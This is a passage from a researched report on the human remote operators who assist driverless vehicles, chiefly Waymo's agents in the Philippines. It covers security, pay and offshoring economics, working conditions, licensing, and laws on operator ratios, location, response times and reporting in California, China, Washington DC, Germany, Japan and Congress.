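Pictures of the street can also be sensitive. Missy Cummings told Colorado Politics that she wasn't sure people had thought through the national security issues of remote operators watching live footage of Washington. A fleet of cars could reveal where a presidential motorcade was from minute to minute, though a single picture may reveal little, since anyone on the pavement can see the motorcade. A car is especially likely to request help, and so to show an agent the scene, when police have closed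 the road. Waymo's spokesman, Ethan Teicher, answered that cybersecurity is central to Waymo's design and that its cars can reject unsafe guidance, but rejecting guidance does not keep the pictures private.

Waymo could send requests from sensitive areas only to agents in the United States, just as it already reserves complex events for them. This would split its pool of agents, so it would need somewhat more staff to keep waiting times the same. Some risk would remain, because an agent in the United States can also leak a picture.

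### Far away or abroad

The Philippines is both far away and a foreign country, which makes it hard to tell which of the two an objection is really about. Two imaginary centres help to separate them. Guam, an American territory in the western Pacific, is more than 9,000 km from California. Windsor, in Canada, is just across the river from Detroit. The table shows which problems Waymo would still have if it moved its Philippine agents to one or the other:

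| Problem | Guam | Windsor |
|---|---|---|
| Added delay from distance | Most of it remains | Almost none |
| Dependence on undersea cables | Remains | None |
| Poor mobile coverage at the car | Remains | Remains |
| Hacked accounts and dishonest agents | Remains | Remains |
| Agents who can see passengers | Remains | Remains |
| Staff outside American jurisdiction | None | Remains |

The added delay is the weakest objection to the Philippine centres, as long as the agents only answer requests. Dependence on undersea cables is a stronger objection, but Waymo can reduce that risk by keeping enough agents in the United States to cover a cable failure. The jurisdiction problem doesn't depend on distance, and it matters most after an incident, when investigators need records and witnesses.

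A law that only required agents to work in the United States would not fix poor mobile coverage, misuse of accounts or access to passengers' pictures. Limits on what agents can see and do would apply to every centre.

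## Pay, jobs and working conditions when operators are overseas

According to The Straits Times, a Waymo spokesman told People magazine that the company uses Filipino workers to help expand its operations globally. Lower pay is another likely reason. Waymo hasn't published what its agents earn in either country, and none of the seven companies gave Markey a pay figure in its letter. The best evidence on pay comes from companies whose staff supervise other kinds of robots.

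### What operators earn

In Manila, people who supervise robots in Japanese shops earn about $250 to $315 a month, roughly as much as a call-centre agent. That would be $1.44 to $1.82 an hour for a 40-hour week. The monthly figures come from Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan’s robots as AI jobs move offshore*, which retells a report by the news site Rest of World. Workers in Colombia who guided delivery robots in California earned about $2 an hour, according to The Hustle's *Human-guided burrito bots raise questions about the future of robo-delivery*.

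Kiwibot, the delivery-robot company, has also advertised for a part-time *Robot Operations Technician* in San Francisco at $20 to $25 an hour. The job is hands-on technical work, so its pay is only a rough guide to what a remote operator in the United States would earn. Some American operators, such as Aurora's, are eligible for an annual bonus, company shares and benefits on top of their wage.

An operator costs more than the hourly wage because of the desk, training and supervision, and a contractor adds a profit margin. The calculations below assume a full cost of $25 an hour in the United States and $5 in the Philippines. The American figure is probably low, since it equals the top advertised wage with none of these extras included.

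### The saving per vehicle

Moving the job abroad saves the difference between the two hourly costs, spread over the vehicles that one operator covers:

saving per vehicle-hour = (American cost − overseas cost) ÷ vehicles per operator

| Vehicles per operator | Example | American cost per vehicle-hour | Overseas cost per vehicle-hour | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote driving | $25.00 | $5.00 | $20.00 |
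| 3 | WeRide in Saudi Arabia | $8.33 | $1.67 | $6.67 |
| 10 | WeRide's overall ratio in 2024 | $2.50 | $0.50 | $2.00 |
| 23 | Waymo, if its cars average 15 mph | $1.09 | $0.22 | $0.87 |
| 43 | Waymo, counting its whole fleet | $0.58 | $0.12 | $0.47 |

A vehicle that needs constant help occupies one operator full-time, so the full $20 applies to that vehicle. If it needs help only occasionally, it shares the operator with dozens of others. The company with the weakest automation can therefore save the most per vehicle by hiring lower-paid staff. Its vehicles also depend most on the operator's judgement and, if somebody drives them remotely, are most affected by a slow connection.

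Low operator wages also weaken the financial case for better automation. Suppose a company has three robots per operator, each robot works 2,000 hours a year, and a $5,000 sensor on each robot would let an operator cover six. With American operators at $25 an hour, the sensor saves $8,333 per robot a year and pays for itself in about seven months. With overseas operators at $5 an hour, it saves $1,667 a year and pays for itself in three years. The company may decide to keep the extra operators instead of buying the sensors.

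On the assumed costs, the roughly 35 agents Waymo has on duty in the Philippines at any time save it $700 an hour. That is $6.1 million a year, or about 29 cents per trip. The total may be enough to justify the political trouble, even though the saving at 43 vehicles per operator is only 47 cents an hour per vehicle. With ten times as many cars at the same ratio, Waymo would save $61 million a year.

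The total saving from employing operators overseas grows with the fleet only if the number of vehicles per operator rises more slowly than the fleet does. Waymo wrote in its reply to Markey that requests don't rise in step with the miles its cars drive. If it doubled both its fleet and its vehicles per operator, it would need the same number of operators and save the same amount by keeping half of them abroad.

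Hiring operators overseas is also a quicker way to save money than improving the technology so that each operator can handle more vehicles. On these figures, it cuts the cost of an operator by 80%, however many vehicles each one handles. To save as much with American staff, Waymo would have to increase the number of vehicles per operator from 43 to 215.

### Delivery robots supervised from Colombia

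Kiwibot's small wheeled robots delivered food to students in Berkeley, California, at no more than 1.5 mph. Workers in Colombia watched through the robots' cameras and sent each robot directions every five to ten seconds, according to Masters of Media's *What's in the box?* (2019). NVIDIA, which supplied the robots' computers, wrote that each worker handled three robots, with a latency of five seconds.

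If all three robots were moving, a worker would have had to send a direction every 1.7 to 3.3 seconds, with hardly any time to look at the scene before each one. The job fell between remote assistance and remote driving, because the worker repeatedly chose the direction while the robot's software controlled the wheels. A five-second delay was tolerable only because the robot travelled no more than 3.4 metres in that time.

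The robots travelled just 200 metres on average, because people brought the meals from town to the campus. A trip of that length takes five minutes at full speed. If the worker split their time among three robots, that time would have cost about 6 cents per trip at $2 an hour, compared with 56 to 69 cents at the San Francisco technician's wage. The difference could decide whether delivering a cheap meal made money.

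The Hustle's conclusion about automation matches the sensor example above. It was cheaper for Kiwibot to pay people $2 an hour than to build an advanced lidar system, which maps a robot's surroundings with lasers. In explaining why it hired in Colombia, Kiwibot mentioned "emerging economies with job market difficulties for youths". Those difficulties make the work an opportunity for young people, but they also explain why workers would accept the pay.

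Cheap labour may have delayed better automation at Kiwibot (renamed Robot.com in May 2025), but it apparently didn't prevent it. According to a company profile on the job site WFH.team, operators in Medellín at first monitored the robots and helped with difficult situations such as street crossings, and the robots later became more autonomous.

### Shop robots supervised from Manila

About 60 people in an office building in Manila's financial district look after robots that restock shelves in more than 300 Japanese convenience stores, according to a Rest of World report reprinted in part by Human Progress. The Tokyo start-up Telexistence makes the robots, and a Philippine company, Astro Robotics, employs the operators, who monitor the machines around the clock. If a robot drops a can, an operator puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to recover it. The job combines continuous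 monitoring with direct control, while Waymo says its Philippine agents do neither.

Exame's *Empresas japonesas contratam trabalhadores filipinos para operar robôs remotamente* (2025) reports that each operator can supervise up to 50 robots, which need a person in about 4% of situations. NVIDIA, also a supplier here, puts the robots' success rate above 98%, so fewer than 2% of attempts would need help. A busy store restocks more than 1,000 drinks a day. An operator covering 50 such stores would face a problem every 43 seconds, day and night, at a 4% failure rate, or every 86 seconds at 2%.

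Each operator probably covers fewer than 50 robots most of the time. If there is one robot per store and the 60 people are the entire workforce, each working 40 hours a week, only about 14 are on duty at any moment. Each then covers about 21 robots, at a wage cost of roughly 7 to 9 cents per robot-hour. A dropped can is also far less urgent than a taxi in a traffic lane, so a ratio from a stockroom can't justify the same ratio on a street.

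Juan Paolo Villonco, the founder of Astro Robotics, said that Japanese shops struggle to find people to stack shelves and that those willing to do it are expensive to hire. The robots let those shops use Filipino labour without bringing workers into Japan, where the government has been cautious about immigration. Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023) presented this as an advantage for the workers, who don't have to relocate, and reported that Astro Robotics sees itself as helping Filipinos gain new skills.

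Exame reports that the operators are outsourced and lack benefits such as health insurance and a pension. Virtual-reality headsets can cause cybersickness, a form of motion sickness. Developers also use data collected while people control the robots to train systems that may no longer need operators, according to Outsource Accelerator. Lionel Robert, a robotics professor at the University of Michigan, said such workers had gone from losing their job to a machine to "becoming the watcher of the machine".

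The Manila operators' work may already be shrinking. In November 2026, FamilyMart, which uses Telexistence's machines, announced that it would introduce drink-restocking robots from January 2027. The robots can put fallen bottles back in place by themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Japan’s FamilyMart to introduce AI-powered drink restocking robots*. If they are successors to the machines the operators supervise, and the feature works reliably, the operators will lose one of their main tasks.

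### Shifts, breaks and mistakes

The contractors that oversee Waymo's Philippine agents provide supervisors, who help during live work and check its quality together with Waymo's own managers. Aurora and Tesla employ their operators directly. The companies' letters to Markey also show large differences in daily conditions:

| Company | Length of shift | Breaks | After a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
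| Waymo | 9 hours | Agents can log out when tired; no fixed interval published | Immediate loss of certificate, then retraining |
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night | Lunch and other breaks, always away from the desk | Investigation of the cause, which may lead to changes in tools or procedures |
| May Mobility | 8 hours 15 minutes | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch | Simulation of the event and counselling; dismissal if serious problems continue |
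| Tesla | 7.5 hours at the desk, plus breaks | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch | Coaching before a return to live work |

Waymo's agents work shorter shifts than Aurora's. Under May Mobility's rule, a 12-hour shift would include lunch and about eight ten-minute breaks. Aurora requires training in managing fatigue, offers time off to operators who are fatigued and bans retaliation against anyone who reports fatigue, but it hasn't published how often its operators rest. The strain also depends on how often requests arrive.

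Waymo relies more on its agents to decide when they need a rest, though it also assesses their mental health and cognitive overload. This is flexible, but agents may hesitate to log out if a contractor counts time away from the queue against them. Outsiders can't tell whether this happens without seeing the contracts. At May Mobility, breaks are compulsory, so workers don't have to admit to being tired to get one.

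Night work is another difference. Waymo's typical shifts run from 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. and 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. Manila is 15 hours ahead of Phoenix, so the busy period at 6 p.m. on a Friday in Phoenix falls at 9 a.m. on Saturday in Manila, but the 8 a.m. rush hour in Phoenix falls at 11 p.m. in Manila. If Philippine agents cover the American morning as well as the American night, they have to work through their own night.

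Team leads at Waymo coach agents every month. Handling time is one of the two measures Waymo uses to judge agents' performance, but the company hasn't published a target for it. A target could pressure agents to answer before they have looked long enough at an unclear picture of a school bus. To avoid this, Waymo could compare handling times only for routine requests, such as checking whether a car is clean, and judge answers to questions that affect safety by correctness alone.

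Waymo randomly tests 45% of its agents for drugs and alcohol every three months, and also tests agents at hiring and on reasonable suspicion. If each selection is independent, an agent has about a 91% chance of at least one random test in a year. Aurora tests applicants, and tests operators when a manager reasonably suspects they are under the influence. May Mobility asks its operators before every shift whether they are sober and well rested, and a manager also assesses them.

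Immediate decertification keeps an agent who has just made a mistake away from live vehicles. It could also make agents reluctant to report their own errors, especially if they lose pay during retraining. Waymo hasn't made clear whether they do. Aurora looks for causes in its software and procedures as well as in the person. That approach would be useful in a case like the one in Austin, where the agent may not have been the only cause.

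### A Philippine licence or an American one

Waymo's overseas agents need a clean driving record and a valid licence recognised by the Philippine Land Transportation Office. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that this is no substitute for an American licence, because road rules vary by location and passing a licence exam shows that a person knows the local ones. Markey's office believes people without that proof shouldn't influence how vehicles move on American roads.

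The concern is sensible, but an American licence is an imperfect test of whether someone knows the local traffic rules, because states issue their own licences and their rules differ. Someone who passed the exam in Michigan hasn't been tested on the rules in Texas or California, yet may answer requests from both. Waymo also plans to operate in London. If agents must hold a local licence to show local knowledge, an agent in Arizona would need a British one to assist cars in London.

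Another weakness of using a driving licence to judge remote assistants is that it requires the ability to handle a car as well as knowledge of the traffic rules, and they need only the knowledge. Some of Motional's remote operators don't have a licence because a physical disability prevents them from getting one, according to correspondence with Markey's office, but they may know the rules as well as any colleague.

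Licences are useful in hiring, though. Aurora requires one partly so it can check an applicant's driving record and exclude people with serious offences. Waymo checks records in the Philippines too, but their usefulness depends on how completely the authorities there record offences.

Waymo says it trains its overseas agents in local road rules and retrains all agents every six months. A test on the rules of each city an agent serves, set or audited by someone outside the company, would address Markey's concern more directly than a licence from any one place, and would apply equally to agents in Michigan.

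Overseas agents must also reach level B2 in English on the Common European Framework of Reference, the fourth of six levels counting up from beginner. A person at B2 can usually hold a conversation with native speakers without strain. That should be enough to read a road sign or a short question on a screen. A shouted exchange with a police officer over a car's loudspeaker would be harder, but Waymo's American team deals with the police.

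### Driving jobs and local jobs

At the Senate hearing, Markey objected to the loss of American jobs as well as the safety risks. NDTV reported him as saying that it was one thing for Uber or Lyft to replace a taxi, but "another thing when the jobs just go completely overseas". He also criticised companies for automating driving jobs while relying on lower-paid workers abroad.

Waymo has moved few jobs abroad compared with the amount of driving it has automated. Its cars drive 4 million miles a week. Human drivers averaging 15 mph would need about 267,000 hours to cover that distance, equivalent to about 6,700 full-time jobs. Waymo needs about 150 people to keep 35 agents on duty in the Philippines around the clock. Bringing all of those jobs to the United States would replace about 2% of the driving work, so Markey's complaint is mostly about automation rather than offshoring.

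This would change if companies used remote driving. With one vehicle per operator, nearly every driver's job could move abroad, and the $20 saved per vehicle-hour would give companies a strong reason to move them.

Drivers can also lose income without losing their jobs. A union that represents Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta says Waymo is driving down their pay (Landymore, 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*). This is plausible, since drivers compete with robotaxis for passengers, but pay can also fall because more people sign up to drive or the apps change their rates. Comparing Atlanta with similar cities that have no robotaxis would help separate these causes.

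Waymo replied to Markey that its remote agents are few compared with the local jobs it supports. It listed mechanics, electricians, builders, cleaners, security staff and the professional drivers who test its technology, and cited hundreds of opportunities in the cities it serves. These jobs are hard to move abroad because the work has to be done on site. But Waymo doesn't subtract the jobs that drivers lose, and it doesn't say what the local jobs pay.

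*Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026) includes an interview with a Waymo depot worker about the human labour behind the cars, which includes removing faeces. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) compares the people who clean and retrieve the cars with those who collect and recharge shared scooters.

Guillaud also repeats a figure of 1.5 workers per Cruise car, whom he describes as remote assistance staff. The figure probably includes other support staff, because Cruise said its cars needed remote assistance 2–4% of the time. If Waymo needed as many workers per car, its 3,000 cars would require 4,500 workers, equivalent to about two-thirds of the driving work the cars do. The number of workers per car would probably fall as the fleet grew.

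Some local work is paid by the task. Fortune (2026) reports that people in Los Angeles have earned up to $24 for closing a Waymo door that a passenger left open, and up to $80 for towing a car. They find the jobs through Honk, an app for tow-truck drivers, and may spend up to an hour looking for the car. Given the cost of fuel and the time spent searching, $24 may be poor pay for Los Angeles, but it is about a tenth of a shop-robot operator's monthly pay in Manila.

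### How Filipinos see the work

Outsourcing employs more than a million people in the Philippines and brings in around $30 billion a year. Some Filipinos see remote robot work as the industry's next stage. An article in the Philippine newspaper Daily Tribune (2025) called it "BPO 2.0", after business process outsourcing, the local name for call-centre and office work done for foreign companies. Workers would manage fleets of robots on the other side of the world instead of talking to Americans.

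Jose Mari Lanuza of the Sigla Research Center, a think tank in Manila, is more critical. He told Rest of World that technology companies were in "a race to the bottom" for cheap labour. The two views are compatible. A job that pays as much as call-centre work may be a good option for the person who takes it, while competition from other low-wage countries keeps the pay from rising as the work becomes more skilled.

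The call-centre jobs may be lost to AI. One Filipino worker told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that foreign companies had come for Filipinos' skill in customer care, "and that's the first to be displaced by AI". In *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Cucio and Hennig (2025) found that a larger share of jobs is at risk of displacement by AI in outsourcing than in any other Philippine sector.

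Remote assistance is unlikely to replace many of those jobs. Even with ten times as many Philippine agents, Waymo would employ about 1,500 people there, while outsourcing employs more than a million. The agents' work also has the same weakness as the shop-robot operators', because Waymo expects its cars to need less and less help per mile. The Daily Tribune article urged the Philippines to teach robotics and AI operations in schools, universities and state technical training, so that Filipinos don't miss out on the better jobs. It also warned that delivery riders and factory workers in the Philippines could have to compete with machines that use the same technology.

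## Rules on ratios and on where operators may sit

As written in March 2026, a California bill would have required robotaxi companies to have at least one remote operator on duty for every three vehicles. By May the bill allowed five vehicles per operator, and by July it no longer specified a number. China set a limit of three vehicles per operator in 2023 and has since loosened it. In Washington, DC, a proposal to let a regulator choose the ratio failed in November 2026.

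Most of these texts put the operator first. A ratio of "one to five or greater" therefore means at most five vehicles per operator.

| Place | Vehicles per operator | Other duties for remote staff | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | At most 3 for driverless taxis | City government must agree to remote staff | Trial guidelines of 2023, since loosened |
| California, first version | At most 3 | Work in the US and hold a California licence | Replaced in May 2026 |
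| California, Senate version | At most 5 | Work in the US and hold a California licence | Replaced by July 2026 |
| California, final law | No number | Remote drivers must be in the US | Signed on 30 September 2026; applies from 1 July 2028 |
| Washington, DC | Regulator could set one | Regulator could limit hours and require a licence | Defeated on 12 November 2026 |
| Germany | No number | Approve manoeuvres and switch the vehicle off | Law of 2021 |
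| Japan | No number | Supervise from the vehicle or remotely | In force since April 2023 |

### How California dropped its ratio

State Senator Dave Cortese wrote the California bill, SB 1246, and the service workers' union SEIU sponsored it. In *No Driver, No Oversight*, Cortese's office promised an end to "one person monitoring dozens of vehicles with no accountability". Waymo describes its own operation differently, saying that its agents answer requests and do not monitor any vehicle continuously.

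The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246* (2026) analyses the strictest version of the bill, dated 24 March. Besides the limit of three vehicles, that version required remote staff to respond immediately to all calls and incidents. A technician had to reach the scene within ten minutes of a crash or a request from the emergency services. Breaking the staffing rule could cost a company $5,000 per violation, and three violations of the bill's provisions were grounds for suspending its permit or cutting its fleet.

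The Senate passed the bill by 27 votes to 9, with the limit raised to five vehicles per remote assistant. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 22 June, then recommended removing the ratio. According to the analysis, Bogg and Birrell's Coventry experiment suggested a ratio of five but also found higher ratios safe. The experiment can't settle the ratio for remote assistants, because it tested people who watch vehicles rather than assist them.

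The committee's better argument was about the pace of change. Driverless vehicles are likely to need less help as they improve, but a ratio set in state law stays the same until legislators amend it. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, which represents the companies, wanted legislators to wait and see how a new rule on answering emergency calls worked.

Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the bill treated remote drivers and remote assistants alike although their jobs differ. This is a serious flaw in the ratio, because a limit of five vehicles per operator is severe for assistants, who only answer requests, but far too loose for remote drivers, who can each control only one moving vehicle.

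The California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes a version of the bill without the ratio. That version instead included a duty to have enough staff to respond immediately to all calls and incidents. The final law is weaker still. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), companies must have the staff to ensure that technicians set out immediately, but the summary mentions no such duty for remote staff.

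It does require enough "communications capacity" for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. This seems to be a response to the San Francisco power cut, when too many cars sent requests for help at once. But connections for 500 sessions are of little use if only 70 people are on duty. On one reading, the requirement is also circular, because a company's staffing sets its maximum. A company with 20 operators who each help one vehicle at a time can never have more than 20 sessions open.

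### China's limit of three

China's Ministry of Transport set its ratio in trial guidelines on the safety of automated transport services, issued in late 2023. The guidelines allow a fully driverless taxi to operate with a remote safety operator instead of one on board, if the city government agrees and the taxi stays within a designated area. There must be at least one remote operator for every three vehicles. This ratio applies to taxis, not to all driverless vehicles in China.

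Human Progress attributes the limit to concerns about road safety and the jobs of millions of taxi drivers. A limit set for safety should rise as vehicles need less help, but one set to protect jobs might stay low no matter how good the vehicles become.

The same account reports that regulators later loosened the requirement, but it doesn't name the decision or give a new number. The ratios that Pony.ai and WeRide have reported, 20 and 40 vehicles per operator, are consistent with a looser rule, but they don't show whether the ministry changed its guidelines or individual cities allowed exceptions. WeRide's figure may also include vehicles abroad.

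A mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles was going through China's approval process in July 2026, according to *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard* (Huang, 2026). The standard could affect staffing even if it sets no ratio, because stricter requirements for how a vehicle handles faults by itself would make it less dependent on a quick human response.

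### Washington, DC's proposal to let a regulator decide

Washington, DC, allows companies to test driverless cars only with a safety driver at the wheel. A bill by Councilmember Charles Allen would have opened the way to a commercial service. The revised text of 9 November would have authorised the city's Department of For-Hire Vehicles to set ratios of remote operators to vehicles, limit operators' hours and require them to hold a driving licence (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*).

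A regulator could have started with a strict ratio and relaxed it as evidence came in, or set one ratio for ordinary days and another for large protests. The department would also have had to decide which vehicles to count. The bill limited each company to 200 vehicles, and Rogers estimates that perhaps a third or more of them would be charging, being cleaned or under repair at any moment. At five vehicles per operator, a company would need 40 operators if the department counted all 200 vehicles, but 27 if it counted the 133 or so on the road.

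A regulator with the power to set a ratio might not set one. The department could have delayed for years, leaving companies with no ratio to plan for.

The bill failed in the council's transportation committee on 12 November, by a vote of 3–3 according to Ibrahim's *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs*. Allen, council chair Phil Mendelson and Christina Henderson voted for it, and Mayor-elect Janeese Lewis George, Zachary Parker and Elissa Silverman voted against. Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* reports that the opponents wanted more work on workers' rights and on local conditions such as motorcades and protests. Lewis George said the city "cannot be a guinea pig". Neither report mentions the powers over remote operators as a reason for the defeat.

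### Germany and Japan

Germany's 2021 amendment to its Road Traffic Act requires a driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", who must be able to switch it off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes, much as Motional's operators do. The vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition by itself if it can't continue. A 2022 ordinance sets the supervisors' qualifications. The Act doesn't set a number of vehicles per supervisor, but the vehicle's keeper must ensure that somebody performs these tasks.

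In Japan, a company needs permission from a prefecture's public safety commission to run a driverless Level 4 service. It must submit an operating plan and appoint a supervisor, who either rides in the vehicle or uses remote monitoring equipment. The Road Traffic Act, as amended from April 2023, sets no ratio of vehicles to supervisors.

In both countries, one person could thus cover three shuttles on a difficult route and ten on an easy one. This flexibility suits the technology better than a single national ratio. But the result also depends on how closely officials examine each company's plan, and residents may never learn what ratio their authority accepted.

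### Which jobs have to stay in the country

The first versions of SB 1246 required every remote driver and assistant to work in the United States and hold a California driving licence. The Senate Judiciary Committee reported that the bill's supporters wanted these requirements to reduce delay and ensure that staff knew California's traffic laws.

The licence rule would have excluded Waymo's agents in Arizona and Michigan as well as those in the Philippines, because a person has to live in California to get a California licence. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation warned that the US Supreme Court has generally been sceptical of state laws that make residence a condition of employment. The committee also argued that remote assistants don't need an American licence because they don't perform the dynamic driving task.

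SEIU replied that automation is replacing human drivers in the United States, so the new jobs it creates should be there too. The union's argument is a coherent reason for keeping assistants in the country even if they work equally well from Manila, but not for requiring them to hold a licence.

The final law requires only remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. Judging by their letters to Markey, none of the seven companies will have to move any staff, since Waymo says its agents in the Philippines don't drive. The rule is still useful because it prevents companies from steering cars from overseas in the future.

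Where operators may sit now depends largely on the definition of a remote driver. The July version of the bill described a remote driver as someone who performs part or all of the driving in real time, including braking and steering. A company could therefore give an overseas operator a great deal of influence, as long as its software turned each suggestion into movement. Koopman takes a broader view and counts any assistance involving vehicle motion as driving. Under that definition, some of Waymo's overseas work would have to move to the United States.

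In 2023 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, similarly recommended a ban on remote driving from abroad until international agreements make it possible to enforce the law against drivers there. Its main concern was jurisdiction, so its objection would apply even to an operator just across the Channel with an excellent connection. Parliament did not include the ban in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which provides for licensing companies that run vehicles with nobody in charge on board.

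A British ban would also apply to more people than California's if it used BSI's definition of remote driving, which includes watching the road from a distance while ready to intervene.

### Requests for federal action

Two members of Congress from opposite parties have asked the federal government to look into remote operators. One of them, Buddy Carter, a Georgia Republican, asked Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy in a letter dated 16 February 2026 to investigate operators based abroad. Carter feared that they might not understand English, American road signs or traffic law. As an example, he cited a fatal crash in California in October 2025 involving a truck driver who he said was in the country illegally. That driver was in the cab, so the crash is no evidence about remote work. Carter proposed no standard for language, delay or location in the letter.

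Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, went further. On 31 March, Senator Markey's office (2026) announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate and would "soon" introduce a bill. The bill would set standards for where remote operators work, how long signals may take, what qualifications operators need and what companies must report. He doesn't appear to have introduced it by November 2026 and has not published its proposed limits, so it is unclear whether it would ban overseas assistants or only set conditions for them.

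Two months earlier, Senator Markey had introduced a separate bill, the AV Safety Data Act. His office says it would require companies to report miles driven, unplanned stoppages and injuries. The announcement contains no rules for remote staff.

The federal proposal closest to California's law is the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which Representative Kevin Mullin introduced on 3 August. It would require a 24-hour hotline and standard guides for emergency crews, and would give NHTSA two years to write minimum performance standards. Waymo supports it, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight, in Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), thinks Congress is unlikely to act on it before the current session ends.

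Congress could also override the state rules. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House in February, contained a clause overriding all state and local laws on driverless vehicles. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee considered the act's passage speculative.

### What a fixed ratio would achieve

The best argument for a fixed ratio is that it forces a company to keep spare operators for days when unusually many vehicles need help. The earlier example of 100 taxis and a tenfold surge in requests shows how much difference the spare operators make. The cost is calculated at $25 per operator-hour.

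| Staffing | Operators | Time busy on a normal day | What happens in the surge | Cost per taxi-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for a 10% chance of waiting on a normal day | 4 | 42% | About 72 taxis are waiting at any moment | $1.00 |
| At most 5 taxis per operator | 20 | 8% | A third of requests wait, for about 18 seconds | $5.00 |
| At most 3 taxis per operator | 34 | 5% | Almost no request waits | $8.50 |

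With California's ratio of five, the company would cope with a surge that overwhelms its competitor, which has only four operators. Cortese's complaint about "understaffed" remote teams is therefore reasonable. However, the company's 20 operators would sit idle for 92% of a normal day, which would cost it an extra $4 per taxi-hour.

A ratio also doesn't adjust for fleet size. A company with 3,000 taxis would need 600 operators under the same rule, although a single pool of about 60 is enough on a normal day. Much of the 600 would be there in case of a citywide failure. The company might prepare for one at lower cost with staff on call, or with software that gets cars through junctions where the traffic lights are out without contacting an operator.

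A company could meet a required ratio and still leave cars waiting too long. It could count customer-service staff who are able to answer requests but rarely do, hire people who have passed only the easiest test, or split operators into small regional teams, so that some sit idle while cars elsewhere wait. Supporters of a ratio could reply that the law can define a qualified operator on duty, but that would take a much longer rule than a single number.

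A fixed ratio would also make overseas staff more attractive. With the costs assumed earlier, moving operators to the Philippines saves 47 cents per vehicle-hour when each operator handles 43 vehicles, but $4 when each handles five. A state that adopts a strict ratio without a location rule may create many new jobs abroad. SB 1246 originally included both rules, which fits SEIU's interest in American jobs.

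Compliance with a ratio rule also depends on the penalty for breaking it. Suppose the company with 100 taxis leaves out 16 of its 20 operators for an eight-hour shift, saving $3,200 in staff costs. If the shift counts as one violation, a $5,000 penalty deters the company only if it expects to be caught more than 64% of the time. Inspectors can't see from the street how many operators are working, so they would need staffing records from the company.

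### Maximum response times

Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies to answer calls from officials on a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. The person who answers must have situational awareness of the vehicle. The rule comes from a 2024 law, AB 1777, and regulations that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) updated in April 2026. It does not cover requests for help that vehicles send to remote operators.

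A 30-second limit directly addresses long waits like those on Waymo's hotline during the San Francisco power cut, and lets each company decide how many people it needs. A company whose cars rarely cause trouble can meet the limit with a small team.

The weakness is that a company could meet the rule by hiring people to answer the phone who can see the vehicle on a map but have to join an internal queue to reach someone able to move it. A time limit on cars' own requests would have a similar loophole, because operators could meet it with hasty answers. The agent in Austin who answered "No" about the school bus, for example, might have met any reasonable limit.

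Supporters of SB 1246 wanted to close the first loophole by limiting how long a company could take to clear a car from a traffic lane. Earlier versions of the bill allowed five minutes for a drivable car and 30 minutes for one that needed field staff or a tow truck. Opponents pointed to the ten-minute limit for technicians and to a stretch of Interstate 40 with more than 60 miles between exits. The Assembly transportation committee agreed that traffic made a fixed arrival time unrealistic.

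This objection is sound for people who have to travel, but it is weak against a time limit for remote staff, who are already at their desks. The final law still leaves the main time limits to others. The DMV must publish guidelines by July 2028 on how soon technicians should arrive. Courts can impose penalties of up to $10,000 per vehicle, but only if a car blocks an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes.

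Meeting another of California's time limits depends less on staffing. Companies must direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official electronic message, and from 2028 they must also acknowledge the message within that time. If software passes the instruction to the whole fleet, the time needed doesn't grow with the number of cars.

It is too early to judge these rules. On 4 July, three days after they took effect, ABC7 San Francisco found numerous Waymo cars idle in heavy traffic in the city, but its report doesn't show whether anyone broke the 30-second limit. On 8 July, NHTSA wrote to the industry about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews.

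If a company fails, the DMV can now reduce its fleet, area or hours, as well as suspend or revoke its permit. Under the 2018 regulations, it had only the last two options, and a regulator might hesitate to take such drastic steps over slow phone calls. A smaller fleet generates fewer requests, so reducing it can bring the workload back in line with the staff without a fixed ratio.

### Compulsory reporting

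Mandatory reporting would stop a company from hiding a queue and let a regulator see whether the number of operators has kept up with the number of requests, though it wouldn't directly prevent queues. It would also give outsiders information they lack, since all seven companies refused to give Markey their request rates voluntarily.

The first version of SB 1246 would have made companies publish monthly figures on how often "manual control" was necessary or remote staff exercised "control". The wording was poor because Waymo, which insists that its agents never control a car, could have reported almost no cases while answering thousands of requests a day.

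The final law requires quarterly data on technicians' response times, stopped vehicles, obstructions, crashes and requests from emergency officials. The DMV will publish a summary for each company. None of these categories covers a car's requests to its operators, so the public will not learn how much human help the cars needed to keep moving.

If companies had to report request rates, they could improve their figures by setting their cars to request help less often, merging several questions into one session, or leaving out requests that the car resolved before an agent answered.

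Supporters of disclosure can answer part of this objection by proposing a common definition of a request and the collection of other figures. The AV Safety Data Act would supply two of these, miles driven and unplanned stoppages. If a company's requests per mile fell by half while its stoppages per mile doubled, its cars would probably be requesting help less often without needing it less. The Act's data would not reveal cases in which a car should have requested help or stopped but did neither, such as when it drove past a school bus. To find those, a regulator would also need records of traffic violations and crash reports.
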